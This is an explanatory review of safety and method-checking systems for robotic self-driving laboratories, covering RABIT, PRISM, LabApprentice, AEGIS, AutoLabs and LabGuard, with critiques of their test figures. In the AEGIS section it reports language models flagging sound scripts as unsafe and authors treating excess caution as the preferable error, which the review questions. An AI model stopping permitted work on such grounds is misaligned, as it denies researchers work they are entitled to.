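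Gujarati and colleagues had tried a statistical method before anyone wrote rules. Their program learned which commands usually follow which, and flagged runs with unlikely sequences. The best version, which predicted each command from the two before it, flagged all three crashes but also 4 of the 22 normal runs, a precision of 43%. It used only command names, so it could not distinguish a move to the right place from a move to the wrong one. An unusual sequence is also weak evidence of danger in a research laboratory, where people constantly write new scripts.

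### Device types, states and rules

RABIT sorts everything on the bench into four types:

- **Containers** hold a substance and usually have a stopper.
- **Robot arms** move around and can pick up, carry and place objects.
- **Dosing systems** add substances to containers.
- **Action devices** are either active or inactive, and when active they heat, stir, shake or do something similar.

Dosing systems and action devices may also have doors. Each type of device has state variables, whose values make up the laboratory state. For example, `deviceDoorStatus` is 1 when a device's door is open, and `robotArmHolding` is 1 when an arm's gripper holds something.

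Each type also has a set of actions, each with a precondition that must be true before RABIT allows the action and a postcondition that should be true afterwards. An arm may enter a device only if `deviceDoorStatus` is 1, and `robotArmInside` should be 1 once it has entered. Picking up a vial requires `robotArmHolding` to be 0 and changes it to 1. Placing the vial requires it to be 1 and changes it back to 0.

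The team drew the rules from three sources. The command logs showed regular habits, such as always opening a door before an arm goes in. The chemists said they worried most about arms hitting equipment or people and about the hotplate exceeding its limit. The existing scripts contained explicit checks that programmers had thought necessary. Where the logs and the chemists disagreed, the team followed the chemists. This seems right, because a log records what people usually do, which may be a matter of convenience.

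The result was 11 general rules, which the team expects to hold in most self-driving laboratories:

| Subject | Rules |
|---|---|
| Doors | An arm may not enter a device with a closed door. A door may not close on an arm. A device with a door may start only with the door shut, and the door must stay shut while it runs. |
| Arms | An arm may move only to an unoccupied place, and may pick something up only if its gripper is empty. |
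| Containers | An action device may run only with a container inside, and the container may not be empty. Substances may pass between two containers only if neither has a stopper on, and only from a filled container to one that is empty or partly filled. |
| Limits | A setting such as temperature or stirring speed may not exceed the device's threshold. |

Four more rules apply only to the Hein Lab. A container must hold a solid before it receives a liquid. Before a container goes into the centrifuge, it must hold both a solid and a liquid, it must have a stopper on, and the red dot on the centrifuge must face north. The first rule reflects how the laboratory runs its experiments, and a different laboratory might have good reasons to add the solid second.

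The rule about limits is the simplest to state mathematically. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a mostly theoretical framework for laboratory safety, writes each limit as a function of the laboratory state that must not rise above zero. For a hotplate at temperature T with a maximum of T_max, the condition is:

T − T_max ≤ 0

The laboratory is within its limits when every such condition holds at once. In RABIT, each threshold applies to a device, so it protects the hotplate better than the contents of the vial. Acetone boils at 56 °C, but if the hotplate's threshold is 150 °C, the checker would allow a command to heat acetone to 100 °C. To stop that command, the checker would need a limit for each substance and a reliable record of what is in the vial.

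### From one command to the next

RABIT gets each command from RATracer, the program that Gujarati and colleagues wrote to collect their logs. RATracer sits between the Python scripts and the devices, and a researcher can usually add it to a script with a single line. When it forwards commands through a separate computer, it delays them by about 2 milliseconds on average. At the start of an experiment, RABIT asks every device for its status and stores the answers as the current state. It then repeats the same steps for every command:

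1. It tests the command's precondition against the current state. If the precondition fails, RABIT alerts the user and stops the experiment.
2. If the command moves an arm and a simulator is available, RABIT checks the whole path for collisions. Without a simulator, it checks only that the destination is free.
3. It uses the postcondition to predict the state that the laboratory should be in afterwards.
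4. It sends the command to the device and then asks all devices for their status again.
5. If the actual state differs from the prediction, RABIT reports a malfunction and stops. Otherwise, the actual state becomes the current state for the next command.

The last step covers errors that no check of the script could find. A door may jam after a correct command to open it, and the next command would then send the arm into the glass. RABIT can catch this only if the device reports the door's position correctly.

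One bug in the published tests illustrates the precondition. In a script that doses powder into a vial, the programmer has deleted the line that reopens the door after dosing. The steps below are based on a one-arm workflow from *Robotic Arm Testbed*, a web page by Systopia, the research group behind RABIT.

| Command | Precondition | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Open the door | | Door open |
| Pick up the vial from the rack | Gripper empty | Arm holds vial |
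| Move into the dosing device | Door open | Arm inside |
| Place the vial | Arm holds vial | Gripper empty |
| Move out of the device | | Arm outside |
| Close the door | Arm outside | Door closed |
| Dose the powder | Door closed | Powder in vial |
| Move into the dosing device | Door open | **Stopped, because the door is closed** |

Every command in this script is valid, and the last one is identical to a command that RABIT allowed five steps earlier. Only the recorded state of the door differs between the two steps. Skreta and colleagues' verifier lacked this kind of information when it passed plans that reused a dirty beaker.

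The missing line is also easy to leave out of a written procedure. Systopia's page lists the steps of another workflow, in which the second arm takes a vial out of the dosing device after the door has closed, but the list doesn't mention reopening the door. The omission is probably only in the description, but if a language model turned the list into a script word for word, the script would send the arm into the closed door.

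For the path check, the team extended the simulator that comes with the laboratory's robot arm. The original simulates the arm but not the other devices, the walls or the platform the arm stands on. The extended version represents each device as a rectangular box with a position and three dimensions. It repeatedly reads the simulated arm's position during a movement and reports a likely collision if the arm meets a box.

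### What RABIT caught

Testing a safety checker requires attempting dangerous actions, which can damage equipment if the checker fails. Wattoo and colleagues therefore did most of their testing on a low-cost copy of the laboratory, with two educational robot arms and devices made of cardboard or adapted from toys. They first tried to break each rule on purpose, either on this copy or in the simulator, and RABIT detected every violation. This shows that they had programmed the rules correctly, but not that the rules cover the mistakes people make.

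For the second test, a collaborator acted as an inexperienced programmer and introduced bugs into working scripts. The collaborator could edit the code but not touch the equipment, and typically added, deleted or changed one or two lines. This produced 16 potentially harmful changes. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the team revised it, and 13 (81%) with the extended simulator as well.

The team also sorted the changes by the damage they could do. The right-hand column gives the results after the revision but without the simulator:

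| Severity | Example | Changes | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Spilling powder | 3 | 1 |
| Medium-low | Dropping a test tube | 1 | 1 |
| Medium-high | Hitting a wall, the platform or a vial rack | 6 | 4 |
| High | Breaking a dosing device | 6 | 6 |

RABIT did best on the costliest mistakes. This makes sense because four of its general rules concern doors, and the dosing device has an expensive door. The severity scale covers damage to property but not injury to people.

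The first result, 8 of 16, is the best guide to how RABIT would do with mistakes its designers had not seen. The team revised the checker after studying the bugs it had missed, so the later figures partly measure how well they fixed known problems. Even if the 16 bugs had been a random sample, the first result would be consistent with a true recall anywhere from 25% to 75% at the 95% confidence level. They were not a random sample, because one person made them up. Wattoo and colleagues warn against treating their detection rate as the likelihood of catching unsafe behaviour in real use.

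The rules apply in the same way whoever wrote the script, but they may catch a different share of the mistakes in scripts written by an AI model. The collaborator broke working scripts by changing a line or two at a time. A model that writes a whole script may make different mistakes, such as misunderstanding what a device does.

RABIT raised no false alarms in any test, but Wattoo and colleagues do not report how many safe commands it checked, so its false alarm rate is hard to estimate.

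### What RABIT missed

The first version missed a collision between the two arms. One arm had just placed a vial in the rack and was waiting above it when the altered script sent the other arm to a point nearby. To predict this collision, RABIT would have needed both arms' positions in a single coordinate system, but the arms came from different manufacturers and each used its own. When the team converted both to a shared system, the calculated positions were wrong by 3 cm on average, which is too much near a rack of vials.

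The team settled for keeping the arms apart in one of two ways. Either only one arm moves at a time, while the others stay folded in a rest position and RABIT treats them as boxes, or an imaginary wall separates the arms, so that both can move but neither can cross. Laboratories often follow such practices already, and RABIT turns them into preconditions that a script cannot skip. With either method, the arms can no longer work together in the same space.

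RABIT also missed a collision caused by a small change to a coordinate. The collaborator lowered the height at which an arm picks up and places vials from 0.10 to 0.08. RABIT raised an alarm when the gripper was empty, but when the gripper held a vial, the vial hit the platform before any alarm because RABIT did not account for the extra length below the gripper. The team fixed this by changing the arm dimensions RABIT uses whenever the arm carries something.

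RABIT was never able to detect a missing vial. When the collaborator deleted the command to pick up the vial, the arm carried out the rest of the experiment with an empty gripper. Swapping the commands that open and close the gripper had the same effect. Wattoo and colleagues explain that the gripper had no pressure sensor and no camera monitored the bench, so RABIT could not detect whether the arm held anything. This fully explains why RABIT missed the swapped commands. It is less clear why it missed the deleted one, since its precondition for placing a vial requires the arm to be holding something, and the paper does not address this.

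The remaining error that RABIT missed arose because one of the arms silently skipped a command if it could not calculate a path to the destination. Suppose a script sends the arm from A to C by way of B, to avoid an obstacle, and a typing error puts B out of reach. The arm skips B and goes straight from A to C, into the obstacle. RABIT compares the expected and actual states after each command, but this did not catch the skipped move, presumably because the state variables record facts such as whether an arm is inside a device, and these stay the same if the arm fails to reach a point in mid-air. When the team replayed the script in the extended simulator, the path from A to C hit a box and RABIT raised the alarm. The simulator was not needed to catch this error on the other arm on the test bench, which reported an error and stopped if it could not calculate a path.

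### What it costs to set up

Checking a command without the simulator takes about 0.03 seconds, which adds 1.5% to the running time. With the simulator, it takes about 2 seconds and more than doubles the running time. For a script with 200 arm movements, the checks would take about 6 seconds without the simulator and nearly 7 minutes with it. Most of the delay comes from the simulator's graphical display, which the team planned to bypass.

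The larger burden is the time people spend setting up the checker. RABIT reads its description of the laboratory from configuration files, which list every device with its type, its position, its door if it has one, and the commands that control it. In a small trial, one Hein Lab researcher received half an hour of training and then spent about three hours filling in the files and adding one custom rule. Finding the mistakes took about four more hours, with the developers' help, before the first workflow would run. One mistake was a minus sign in a coordinate that should have been positive. Wrong coordinates were also among the bugs that RABIT was supposed to catch in scripts, so a checker of this kind moves some of the risk from the script to the configuration. This is an advantage because a laboratory keeps writing new scripts but writes its configuration only once.

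After the setup, the researcher tried several unsafe actions, such as lowering the arm into the vial rack and dosing more powder than a vial could hold, and RABIT detected them all. The researcher thought RABIT was useful for training newcomers and for changing workflows, but wanted it to be more adaptable before using it with complex setups. RABIT allowed only one command for each action, although the arm had several ways to move, and the boxes it used to represent devices fitted some of them badly. The centrifuge, for example, is closer to a hemisphere, so a box large enough to contain it also includes empty space that the arm is then not allowed to enter.

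The team also visited the Berlinguette Lab, a materials laboratory at the same university, to see whether the scheme would work there. Most of the equipment fitted the four types. For example, a machine that takes caps off vials counts as an action device, as does a spin coater, which spreads a thin film by spinning. But an x-ray instrument performed several actions at once, which the definition of an action device does not allow, and some shapes were again a problem. The team did not install RABIT, so it based these conclusions on looking around and talking to the staff.

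The staff also worried about people's safety, which RABIT does not cover because no state variable records where anyone is standing. They had once used sensors for this purpose but stopped because of concerns about malfunctions and frequent false alarms.

### When an AI agent writes the movements

More recent systems apply similar checks to AI-written scripts. *PRISM* (Hsu, Setty and colleagues, 2026) runs each AI-written protocol in a digital twin, a detailed virtual copy of the laboratory at Argonne National Laboratory, before the protocol reaches the equipment. The simulation stops if objects collide unexpectedly, if an arm reaches for a plate that is not there or tries to place one it does not hold, or if a position is out of reach. It then describes the error in plain English, and the model revises the protocol until it runs without errors.

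The digital twin would catch a deleted pick-up command, because the simulated gripper would be empty when it had to place the plate, but it would not detect a real gripper dropping a plate. It also does not simulate liquids or reactions, so a protocol can pass without making scientific sense. Hsu and colleagues have a researcher read the final protocol for this reason, and because the model may have made the experiment less scientifically sound while fixing a collision.

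In Xu, Jia and colleagues' *LabApprentice* (2026), the AI works with much less preparation. Claude Opus 5.5 writes code for a robot arm during the experiment, for tasks such as pouring water and heating a beaker. Every arm movement goes through a separate program that the researchers wrote and told the agent not to edit. This program rejects any movement that would exceed the joints' limits, turn a joint faster than 30° per second, or start more than 2° away from the arm's actual position. It also rejects a movement if another is still under way or if the program's last reading of the joints is more than half a second old.

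The collision check is weaker. The program checks only that one point on the arm, at the tool, stays above a minimum height and outside a set of boxes that represent obstacles. It does not check the elbow or an object hanging below the gripper. Much the same gap let RABIT's arm smash a vial into the platform. The agent also supplies the boxes with its request, so if it overlooks a beaker, the path will be planned and checked as if the beaker weren't there. For straight-line moves of the tool, the program runs this check only if the agent's request includes the limits.

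RABIT's boxes came from a person who did not help write the faulty script. That person also made errors, but they were unlikely to match the programmer's. If an agent both plans the movement and describes the obstacles, one mistake can affect both, and the check can miss it.

Entering every device by hand becomes impractical if the laboratory changes often. In *Self-Building Labs*, Bai, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an agent build the whole digital twin from photographs and model numbers. The agent looks for the manufacturers' 3D models, builds approximate ones if there are none, and corrects the positions with a camera on the robot arm's wrist. A motion planner then finds paths that avoid collisions in the twin. The remaining errors are small enough for carrying a plate across the room but too large for gripping or inserting it, which requires millimetre precision.

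For these movements, the agent relies on feedback from the real robot. Bai and colleagues limit the arm's speed and stop it if its force sensors detect unexpected contact. A person can also stop the whole workflow from a separate control. The force sensors do not depend on the agent's map, so they still work if the map is wrong. But they respond only after the arm has touched something, and the speed limit keeps that first contact gentle.

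### Stopping halfway

All these systems respond to danger by stopping, which is not always safe. RABIT stops immediately because the Hein Lab recommended it. Wattoo and colleagues point out that stopping may leave a robot arm in mid-air holding a volatile substance, where somebody could walk into it. They suggest moving to a safe state in such cases, but RABIT does not do this.

Stopping the script may also leave the devices running. RABIT halts an experiment by raising an error in the Python program, which then sends no more commands. If the hotplate is on at that moment, the program never sends the command to turn it off.

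The program in *LabApprentice* accepts a stop command at any time and halts the arm where it is. Refusing the command would be worse, but a cup that halts while tilted keeps pouring, and even a normal pour does not end immediately. Water kept arriving in the dish after Xu and colleagues' agent stopped pouring, so the agent learned to stop 0.8 g early, and later 1.2 g early.

*Safe-SDL* proposes rolling back a failed operation, as a database undoes a half-finished transaction. A laboratory can reverse some steps, such as by reopening a door or returning a vial to its rack if the way back is clear. But it cannot separate two liquids that have reacted, and if a reaction needs constant stirring or cooling, the safest response may be to continue.

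Checking the complete script before it starts can prevent some cases in which a blocked command leaves the laboratory in an unsafe state. Suppose a script tells an arm to pick up an open vial of solvent and carry it into a device with a closed door. RABIT allows the first command and blocks the second, so the arm stops with the open vial in its gripper. Running the script in the simulator first would have revealed the closed door while the vial was still in the rack. A simulator run would not catch a door that jams during the experiment. To handle that, the checker would have to confirm before each command that the laboratory could still reach a safe state if the next one failed. Some formal methods include this condition, but RABIT's preconditions do not.

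## Checking rules of the experimental method in robot code

A robot script can avoid every collision and every hazardous mixture and still produce worthless data. For example, PCR detects DNA by copying it many times. A PCR run normally includes a no-template control, a well that gets every ingredient except the DNA under test (the template). A signal in this well means the run is contaminated. Thirty rounds of doubling turn one molecule into about a billion, so a pipette tip that has touched the template can carry enough DNA into the control to cause a false signal. Biologists therefore use a fresh tip for the control.

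Breaking a rule like this corrupts data but rarely endangers anyone. Some errors are dangerous, such as leaving out the step that cools a heated plate, but most just waste time and reagents. They do more harm in a self-driving laboratory than at an ordinary bench, because one bad measurement can lead the software to choose many later experiments badly before anyone notices.

Other rules concern the order of steps. The Bradford assay measures protein by comparing a sample's colour with standards of known concentration. Suppose one tip dispenses 100 µL of each standard and carries 1 µL over into the next well. If a standard of 10 µg/mL follows one of 1,000 µg/mL, the leftover liquid roughly doubles the weaker standard's concentration. In the opposite order, the stronger standard's concentration changes by only 1%, so the rule is to dispense the standards from lowest to highest concentration.

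### Why the simulator accepts a flawed experiment

The simulator for the Opentrons OT-2, the pipetting robot in the coloured-water test, passes scripts that break such rules. According to Opentrons' *Execute and Simulate*, it either raises an error or returns a log of the commands the robot would carry out. The company's app also analyses scripts, and *Protocol Visualization* gives the example of a dilution that runs out of tips before the last transfer. These tools check whether the robot can carry out the commands. The robot can use one tip for several wells, and doing so is often sensible, for instance when filling empty wells with the same buffer. Reusing tips also makes a script less likely to run out of them.

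The simulator also lacks the information needed to apply a rule about controls. Python scripts for the OT-2 do not have to label their liquids, so a script can use well H12 as the control without identifying it as one.

Default settings make the problem worse. According to Opentrons' *Complex Command Parameters*, a command that moves liquid into several wells uses one tip throughout unless the programmer chooses otherwise. Setting the tip option to "always" gives a new tip for every transfer, except in `distribute()` and `consolidate()`, which still use a single tip. `distribute()` also ignores an instruction to mix after dispensing. A line of code can therefore appear to follow a rule while the robot breaks it. Opentrons advises users worried about contamination to do a dry run and watch the tips.

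### A rule base for assays

Setty, Ramanathan and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, describe a checker for OT-2 scripts that does cover the experimental method. The team works at Argonne National Laboratory, where PRISM also comes from. In PRISM, an AI agent criticises each plan in general terms before the simulation, looking for missing information or inconsistent volumes. AEGIS adds explicit rules for particular assays. (It also has a camera that monitors the pipette during the run.)

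The rule base has 22 rules, and the test scripts come from five families of assay: serial dilution, PCR, the Bradford assay, treating cells with drugs, and general liquid transfers. Some rules concern contamination and the order of wells. Others require a particular step, such as mixing after each dilution, or require liquid to go from the right source to the right place, so that a drug never reaches an untreated control well. Each rule has an identifier, a statement in plain English, a severity level and the assays it applies to. It may also list features of the code to look for. A laboratory can add a new family of assays by editing the rules file, without changing the program.

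A language model applies the rules. It receives the rule base, the script and a guide to the Opentrons commands in one prompt. It identifies the assay, goes through the rules one by one, lists the wells affected by each violation and gives a verdict of pass or fail. The model needs the guide to account for the default tip settings.

### Rules alone, a model alone, and both together

Setty and colleagues tested AEGIS on 24 scripts. They took 11 that they believed correct from Opentrons' tutorials and protocol library, and planted one error in each of the other 13. The models flagged two of the 11, both serial dilutions from the official tutorials, and the team confirmed that these reused tips where they should not have. After relabelling, the test had 15 faulty scripts and 9 correct ones.

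The team ran five language models with the rule base and without it. The false alarms in this table are out of the 9 sound scripts:

| | F1, model alone | False alarms | F1, model with rules | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 0.800 | 6 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0.789 | 8 | 0.968 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.909 | 3 | 0.968 | 1 |
| GPT-4o | 0.789 | 8 | 0.938 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.789 | 8 | 0.909 | 3 |

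A third version used the rules without a model. It searched the code for fixed text patterns, missed five faulty scripts and scored 0.741. The remaining counts follow from the published scores and errors. The counts below are derived in this way, and the last row is a hypothetical program that stops every script:

| | Faulty, caught | Faulty, missed | Sound, stopped | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 10 | 5 | 2 | 20/27 = 0.741 |
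| Best models with rules | 15 | 0 | 1 | 30/31 = 0.968 |
| Stop everything | 15 | 0 | 9 | 30/39 = 0.769 |

A checker that stopped every script would get a higher F1 score than the rules alone, because most of the scripts are faulty and F1 does not count sound scripts that are correctly passed. GPT-4o without rules came close to stopping everything and passed only one sound script. Its higher score therefore does not make it a more useful checker than the text patterns, which passed seven sound scripts.

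The models raised far fewer false alarms with the rule base. The rules helped the weaker models most and made a difference of only two scripts for Claude Opus 4. Nemotron-3 Ultra, whose weights anyone can download, tied with the best proprietary models, though it took about 57 seconds per script, compared with 6 for GPT-4o. That delay hardly matters before a run that lasts hours. All five models are now well behind the best available, so a current model might need the rules less.

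The figures for o4-mini without rules are slightly inconsistent. Six false alarms and no misses would give an F1 of 0.833. The published 0.800 would be correct if the model had missed one of the 15 faulty scripts, but Setty and colleagues report that no model missed any.

Relabelling the tutorials after the models had flagged them could have favoured the models, but it did not change the ranking. With the original labels, the derived scores would be 0.897 for the best models with rules and 0.720 for the rules alone.

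### Loops, defaults and functions

Four of the five errors that the text patterns missed depend on what the code does when it runs. Suppose a script uses one transfer command to add a reagent to wells that already contain template DNA and then to the control. The violation comes from the default setting, which keeps one tip for the whole command. Because the line does not mention tips, a search for suspicious tip settings finds nothing. If the command is inside a loop, the checker also has to work out which wells each repetition touches.

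Functions cause a similar problem. A programmer may write a function that adds diluent from whichever reservoir is specified elsewhere in the script, and then specify the wrong one forty lines later. Each piece of code looks fine on its own, so a checker has to trace the reservoir's name from one to the other to find the mistake. The fifth miss occurred because one of the faulty tutorials reused tips in a form that the patterns did not include.

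These failures show that searching for text patterns is a weak method, but deterministic programs can do much more. Compilers routinely follow values through functions, and BioScript's compiler checks every loop and branch. Opentrons' simulator already turns a script into single steps. Opentrons describes a log that includes nested commands, such as drawing up liquid as part of mixing as part of a transfer. In such a log, the defaults have been applied and the loops are written out in full, so a tip that enters two wells is easy to find. Setty and colleagues did not compare their rules with this kind of analysis, so their 0.741 is the score of one simple pattern matcher. A better deterministic checker might score considerably higher.

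Such a checker would also have limits. A log records only one run, and a script that branches on a sensor reading could behave differently next time. The log also doesn't record what each well is for. It may show that a tip went from A1 to H12, but the rule applies only if A1 holds template and H12 is the control. The language models in AEGIS inferred such information from variable names, comments and code structure, and all five identified the assay correctly in all 24 scripts. A deterministic checker would need someone to declare the purpose of each well.

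### When a language model applies the rules

The rules in AEGIS remain explicit, and each alarm is easy to check because it cites the rule and the wells involved. In three extra scripts with two or three planted errors each, Claude Opus 4 found all eight errors and cited them correctly. It also pointed out one further contamination that the errors would cause.

But the verdict is no longer deterministic, and it may also change if the provider replaces the model, even if the rules file stays the same. A person can verify an alarm from the reason given with it, but verifying a pass means doing the check again, because the model may have misread the code or skipped a rule. AEGIS calls the model once per script. Setty and colleagues suggest that calling it several times might reduce false alarms, but they did not try this, partly because repeated calls in their camera system tended to produce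 the same mistakes.

When given the rules, Claude Opus 4 raised one false alarm, in which it misapplied a correct rule. The script explicitly picked up a new tip before each transfer and dropped it afterward, but the model flagged the script as potentially unsafe, apparently because this arrangement was unusual. Counting the tips in the simulator's log would have shown that every transfer used a fresh one.

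Setty and colleagues expect AEGIS to be overcautious with unfamiliar assays too, because the models without rules raised more alarms, and they consider excess caution the right kind of error. The prediction doesn't quite follow, because the rules reduce false alarms by telling the model what to look for, which might also lead it to ignore a real error that no rule mentions. The benchmark cannot show whether this happens, since every planted error violates a rule already in the database. The team therefore calls it a test of rule coverage and does not claim that AEGIS detects every kind of error.

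The benchmark is also small. The 13 planted errors test at most 13 of the 22 rules. Even if the scripts had been a random sample, catching all 15 faulty ones would be consistent with a recall as low as 82% at the 95% confidence level. Stopping one of 9 sound scripts is consistent with a false alarm rate from below 1% to 48%. If the rate is one in nine and 10 of every 100 scripts are faulty, about half of all alarms would be false.

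*LabCompiler* includes a much larger test, on written protocols instead of code. It has 2,000 biology protocols with one deliberate error each, of four kinds: a wrong value or reagent, a missing step, a contradiction between steps, and an instruction too vague to follow. Another 259 protocols contain mistakes made by teams in iGEM, a synthetic biology competition. Claude Opus 5, a newer model than any in the AEGIS test, correctly named the kind of error in 65% of the altered protocols on average. It did best on wrong values, at 79%, and worst on vague instructions, at 47%.

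Naming an error is harder than marking a script as failed, and since every protocol contained an error, the test did not measure false alarms. The 65% is therefore not comparable with AEGIS's recall, but it suggests that AEGIS found every planted error partly because its test was narrow. The larger test also supports the use of written guidance. *LabCompiler*'s screening stage, built on DeepSeek-V4-Pro, classified 54% of the iGEM errors correctly, and 77% when it could also consult troubleshooting notes distilled from earlier corrections.

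### AutoLabs and its checklist

AEGIS checks a script but does not correct it. *AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory that reviews and rewrites its own protocols. AI agents turn a chemist's request into steps for Big Kahuna, a large liquid-handling robot. The team added a final review because the model tended to stop following its instructions during long conversations.

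The review comes in two versions. Guided self-checks are a series of seven prompts, each about one aspect of the protocol:

- whether it adds each chemical in as few steps as possible
- whether solids are in milligrams and liquids in microlitres
- whether heating, stirring and shaking last long enough
- whether the plates match the vial sizes
- whether the solvents and their volumes are right
- whether transfers between plates name the correct source and destination
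- whether each addition has the right structure and labels

Unguided self-checks use a single prompt to look for mistakes of any kind, and the model may revise the protocol up to five times. In *Inside AutoLabs*, Rock-Torcivia (2026) quotes Panapitiya as saying that the process can repeat until "the system is confident" that no errors remain. In CLAIRify, by contrast, a plan was acceptable only once it passed a deterministic verifier.

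Panapitiya and colleagues tried 20 versions of the system on five experiments, with ten runs each. They compared the finished protocols with an expert's, so they measured how the checks changed the protocols but not how many errors each check caught or missed. Guided checks improved F1, which here measures how well the steps match the expert's. Unguided checks were better at correcting the amounts of chemicals, reducing the error by 37% in the simplest version of the system and by more than half in the others. However, they lowered F1, mainly because the model split the water into several additions, which was wasteful but could still give the right total.

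The comparison does not isolate the effect of the checklist. The unguided checks always used o3-mini, a model trained to reason at length, even when the weaker GPT-4o had written the protocol. Panapitiya and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of model was probably decisive in improving the amounts.

The extra water also shows that a model can fail to follow a written rule. The system's instructions and the first guided check both call for as few additions as possible, yet versions of AutoLabs that relied fully on o3-mini kept adding water in several steps. Inconsistent units also remained, despite a check for them. Panapitiya and colleagues write that putting constraints in a prompt "does not guarantee compliance". Some checks on the list don't need a model. An ordinary program can compare units or match a plate to a vial size and get the same answer every time, though it is harder to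 write a rule for whether a solvent suits the reaction.

A systems engineer who knew Big Kahuna well worked through all five experiments with AutoLabs and improved most of the protocols, but did not notice that one lacked stirring commands and another assigned caps to the wrong plate. All the protocols from these sessions loaded into the robot's software, and all five experiments ran in its simulation mode. Panapitiya and colleagues recommend that experts concentrate on experimental design and leave such procedural details to rigorous automated checks.

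## Turning written safety rules into checks a machine can run

AEGIS can keep its 22 rules as English sentences because a language model reads them before every run, but a deterministic checker needs conditions that an ordinary program can evaluate. Laboratories have plenty of written rules in safety manuals, operating procedures and the hazard statements on chemical labels, but people wrote them for other people. Making a rule usable by a program, which engineers call specification, involves finding it in the text, naming the substances it concerns, deciding which robot actions should trigger it, stating the exact condition, and choosing what happens when an action breaks it.

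In *LabGuard*, Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to turn written safety rules into structured rules, which a compiler then turns into runtime monitors. They tested the translations and the finished monitors separately, so the results can show at which stage protection is lost.

### One rule in six fields

Their published example starts from the sentence "Do not mix with sodium hypochlorite during operations." Sodium hypochlorite is the active ingredient of bleach, and the rule is about hydrochloric acid. The structured version has six fields:

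| Field | Value in the example | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Constraint type | Chemical incompatibility | Selects the kind of check |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite | Connects the rule to containers in the laboratory |
| Action scope | Pour, transfer, mix | Determines which actions trigger the check |
| Condition | The destination container must not already contain an incompatible substance | Tested against the laboratory state |
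| Severity | High | Sets the priority of the log entry |
| Response | Block | Determines what happens to the action |

The sentence contains little of this. It mentions bleach and mixing but not the acid, which a human reader would presumably know from the page or label where the sentence appears. The translator also has to work out that a robot can mix two liquids by pouring or transferring one into the other, and then pick a severity and a response. Omissions are easy to overlook. If the action scope lacked "pour", the monitor would never run when the robot poured acid into bleach, even if the other five fields were right.

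### From the rule to a monitor

The compiler uses the constraint type to pick a check from a library that programmers wrote in advance. For the bleach rule, it picks the check for incompatible materials and fills in the substances. For other types of rule, it might fill in a temperature limit or a spatial boundary.

The check for incompatible materials relies on a registry, which lists for each substance the others that it must not meet. For substances a and b, the test is:

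compatible(a, b) = 1 if b is not on a's list and a is not on b's list, and 0 otherwise

Suppose the robot's controller proposes to pour hydrochloric acid into a beaker. The rule covers pouring, so the monitor looks up what the beaker contains. If it contains bleach, the monitor blocks the action. If it is empty, the monitor allows the action and the software records that the beaker now holds acid. No language model runs during this loop, so the decision depends only on the rule, the registry, the recorded state and the proposed action. Any mistake the model made happened before the run, when there was time to find it.

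The compiler rejects a rule that is malformed, that involves a substance missing from the registry, or that needs a check nobody has programmed. A rejected rule produces no monitor, so unless a person follows it up, the robot can still do what the rule prohibits. The registry test can also let unsafe combinations through, because it treats every unlisted pair of substances as compatible.

### How accurately the model translates

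The training and test data come from 203 rules. Yang and colleagues took 71 from laboratory safety manuals, 62 from hazard statements in PubChem and 20 from chemical safety references, and experts wrote another 50 for robot controllers. Paraphrasing turned these into 812 examples. Five annotators with a background in chemistry or robotics reviewed every rule and paraphrase, and each label needed at least three votes. The examples cover 15 constraint types, from chemical incompatibility, with 132 examples, to force limits, with 20. Since each rule appears in about four versions, the force examples come from only about five rules.

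In the most informative test, the model trained on all sources but one, then translated rules from the source left out, such as the safety manuals. This is much like a laboratory feeding in its own documents. The best system combined a model fine-tuned (given extra training) on these examples with text patterns that recognise substance names. It identified the actions that should trigger a rule with an F1 of 79.4 out of 100, but reproduced the exact condition only 23.1% of the time.

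There is often more than one correct way to write a condition, so we can't conclude that 77% of the conditions were mistaken. Habib, Zhang and Haider (2026) measured how much difference this can make in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs*. Their system translated 714 sentences about who may use which data, such as patient records. Only 44.5% of the translations matched the reference exactly, but the team judged 95.7% to be faithful after comparing them with the source sentences.

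We also cannot assume that most of LabGuard's mismatches were harmless. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026) tests translation into temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time, and counts any formula logically equivalent to the intended one as correct, even if it is written differently. Even by that more generous standard, only 27.8% of the formulas had the right meaning, although 93.7% were well formed. In *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, a review of 38 studies, Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) cite a benchmark on which 24.8% to 34.2% of translations into a planning language were correct in meaning. They call specification the bottleneck for the whole field, but rate the evidence for most of the field's main claims as very weak. LabGuard's conditions probably lie somewhere between these results and those of Habib and colleagues, but the published scores do not show where.

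An unfamiliar chemical seems to cause less trouble than an unfamiliar kind of document. When Yang and colleagues held back the rules about hydrochloric acid instead of a whole source, F1 rose to 91.8 and exact matches to 57.2%, though that test had only nine rules.

### Translation errors and coverage gaps

What matters in the end is whether the monitors stop dangerous actions. Yang and colleagues wrote 100 short scenarios, 70 unsafe and 30 safe, and replayed them through monitors built from different translations. "Perfect translation" in this table means the annotators' own labels:

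| Source of the rules | Unsafe scenarios caught | Unsafe scenarios missed | Safe scenarios stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | 7 | 63 | 1 |
| Text patterns alone | 34 | 36 | 9 |
| Best translation system | 41 | 29 | 7 |
| Perfect translation | 54 | 16 | 4 |

The best system's 29 misses have two causes. Thirteen are translation errors, where a correctly translated rule would have caught the danger. The other 16 are coverage gaps, which even a perfect translation would miss because they fall outside the schema, the set of rule types and checks that LabGuard can express. For example, some would need a monitor that tracks the heat a reaction releases, and the library has none.

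A better language model could recover at most 13 of the 29. For the other 16, a programmer has to write new kinds of check, and the laboratory may also need new sensors or data to run them. Four of the false alarms occur even with perfect translation, so they come from the rules or the checks themselves. Translation errors account for the net increase to seven.

The 16 depends on which scenarios Yang and colleagues chose, so it does not estimate how many real hazards such a checker would miss. The test also leaves out hazards that nobody thought of. The 7 "catches" without any safety layer suggest that the scoring credits the rules with some catches they did not cause.

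Stopping 7 of 30 safe scenarios would be a serious nuisance in daily use. If 10 of every 1,000 plans were dangerous, the same rates would produce about 6 correct alarms and 231 false ones. Safe scenarios in a stress test are probably trickier than ordinary safe plans, though, so the false-alarm rate in practice should be lower.

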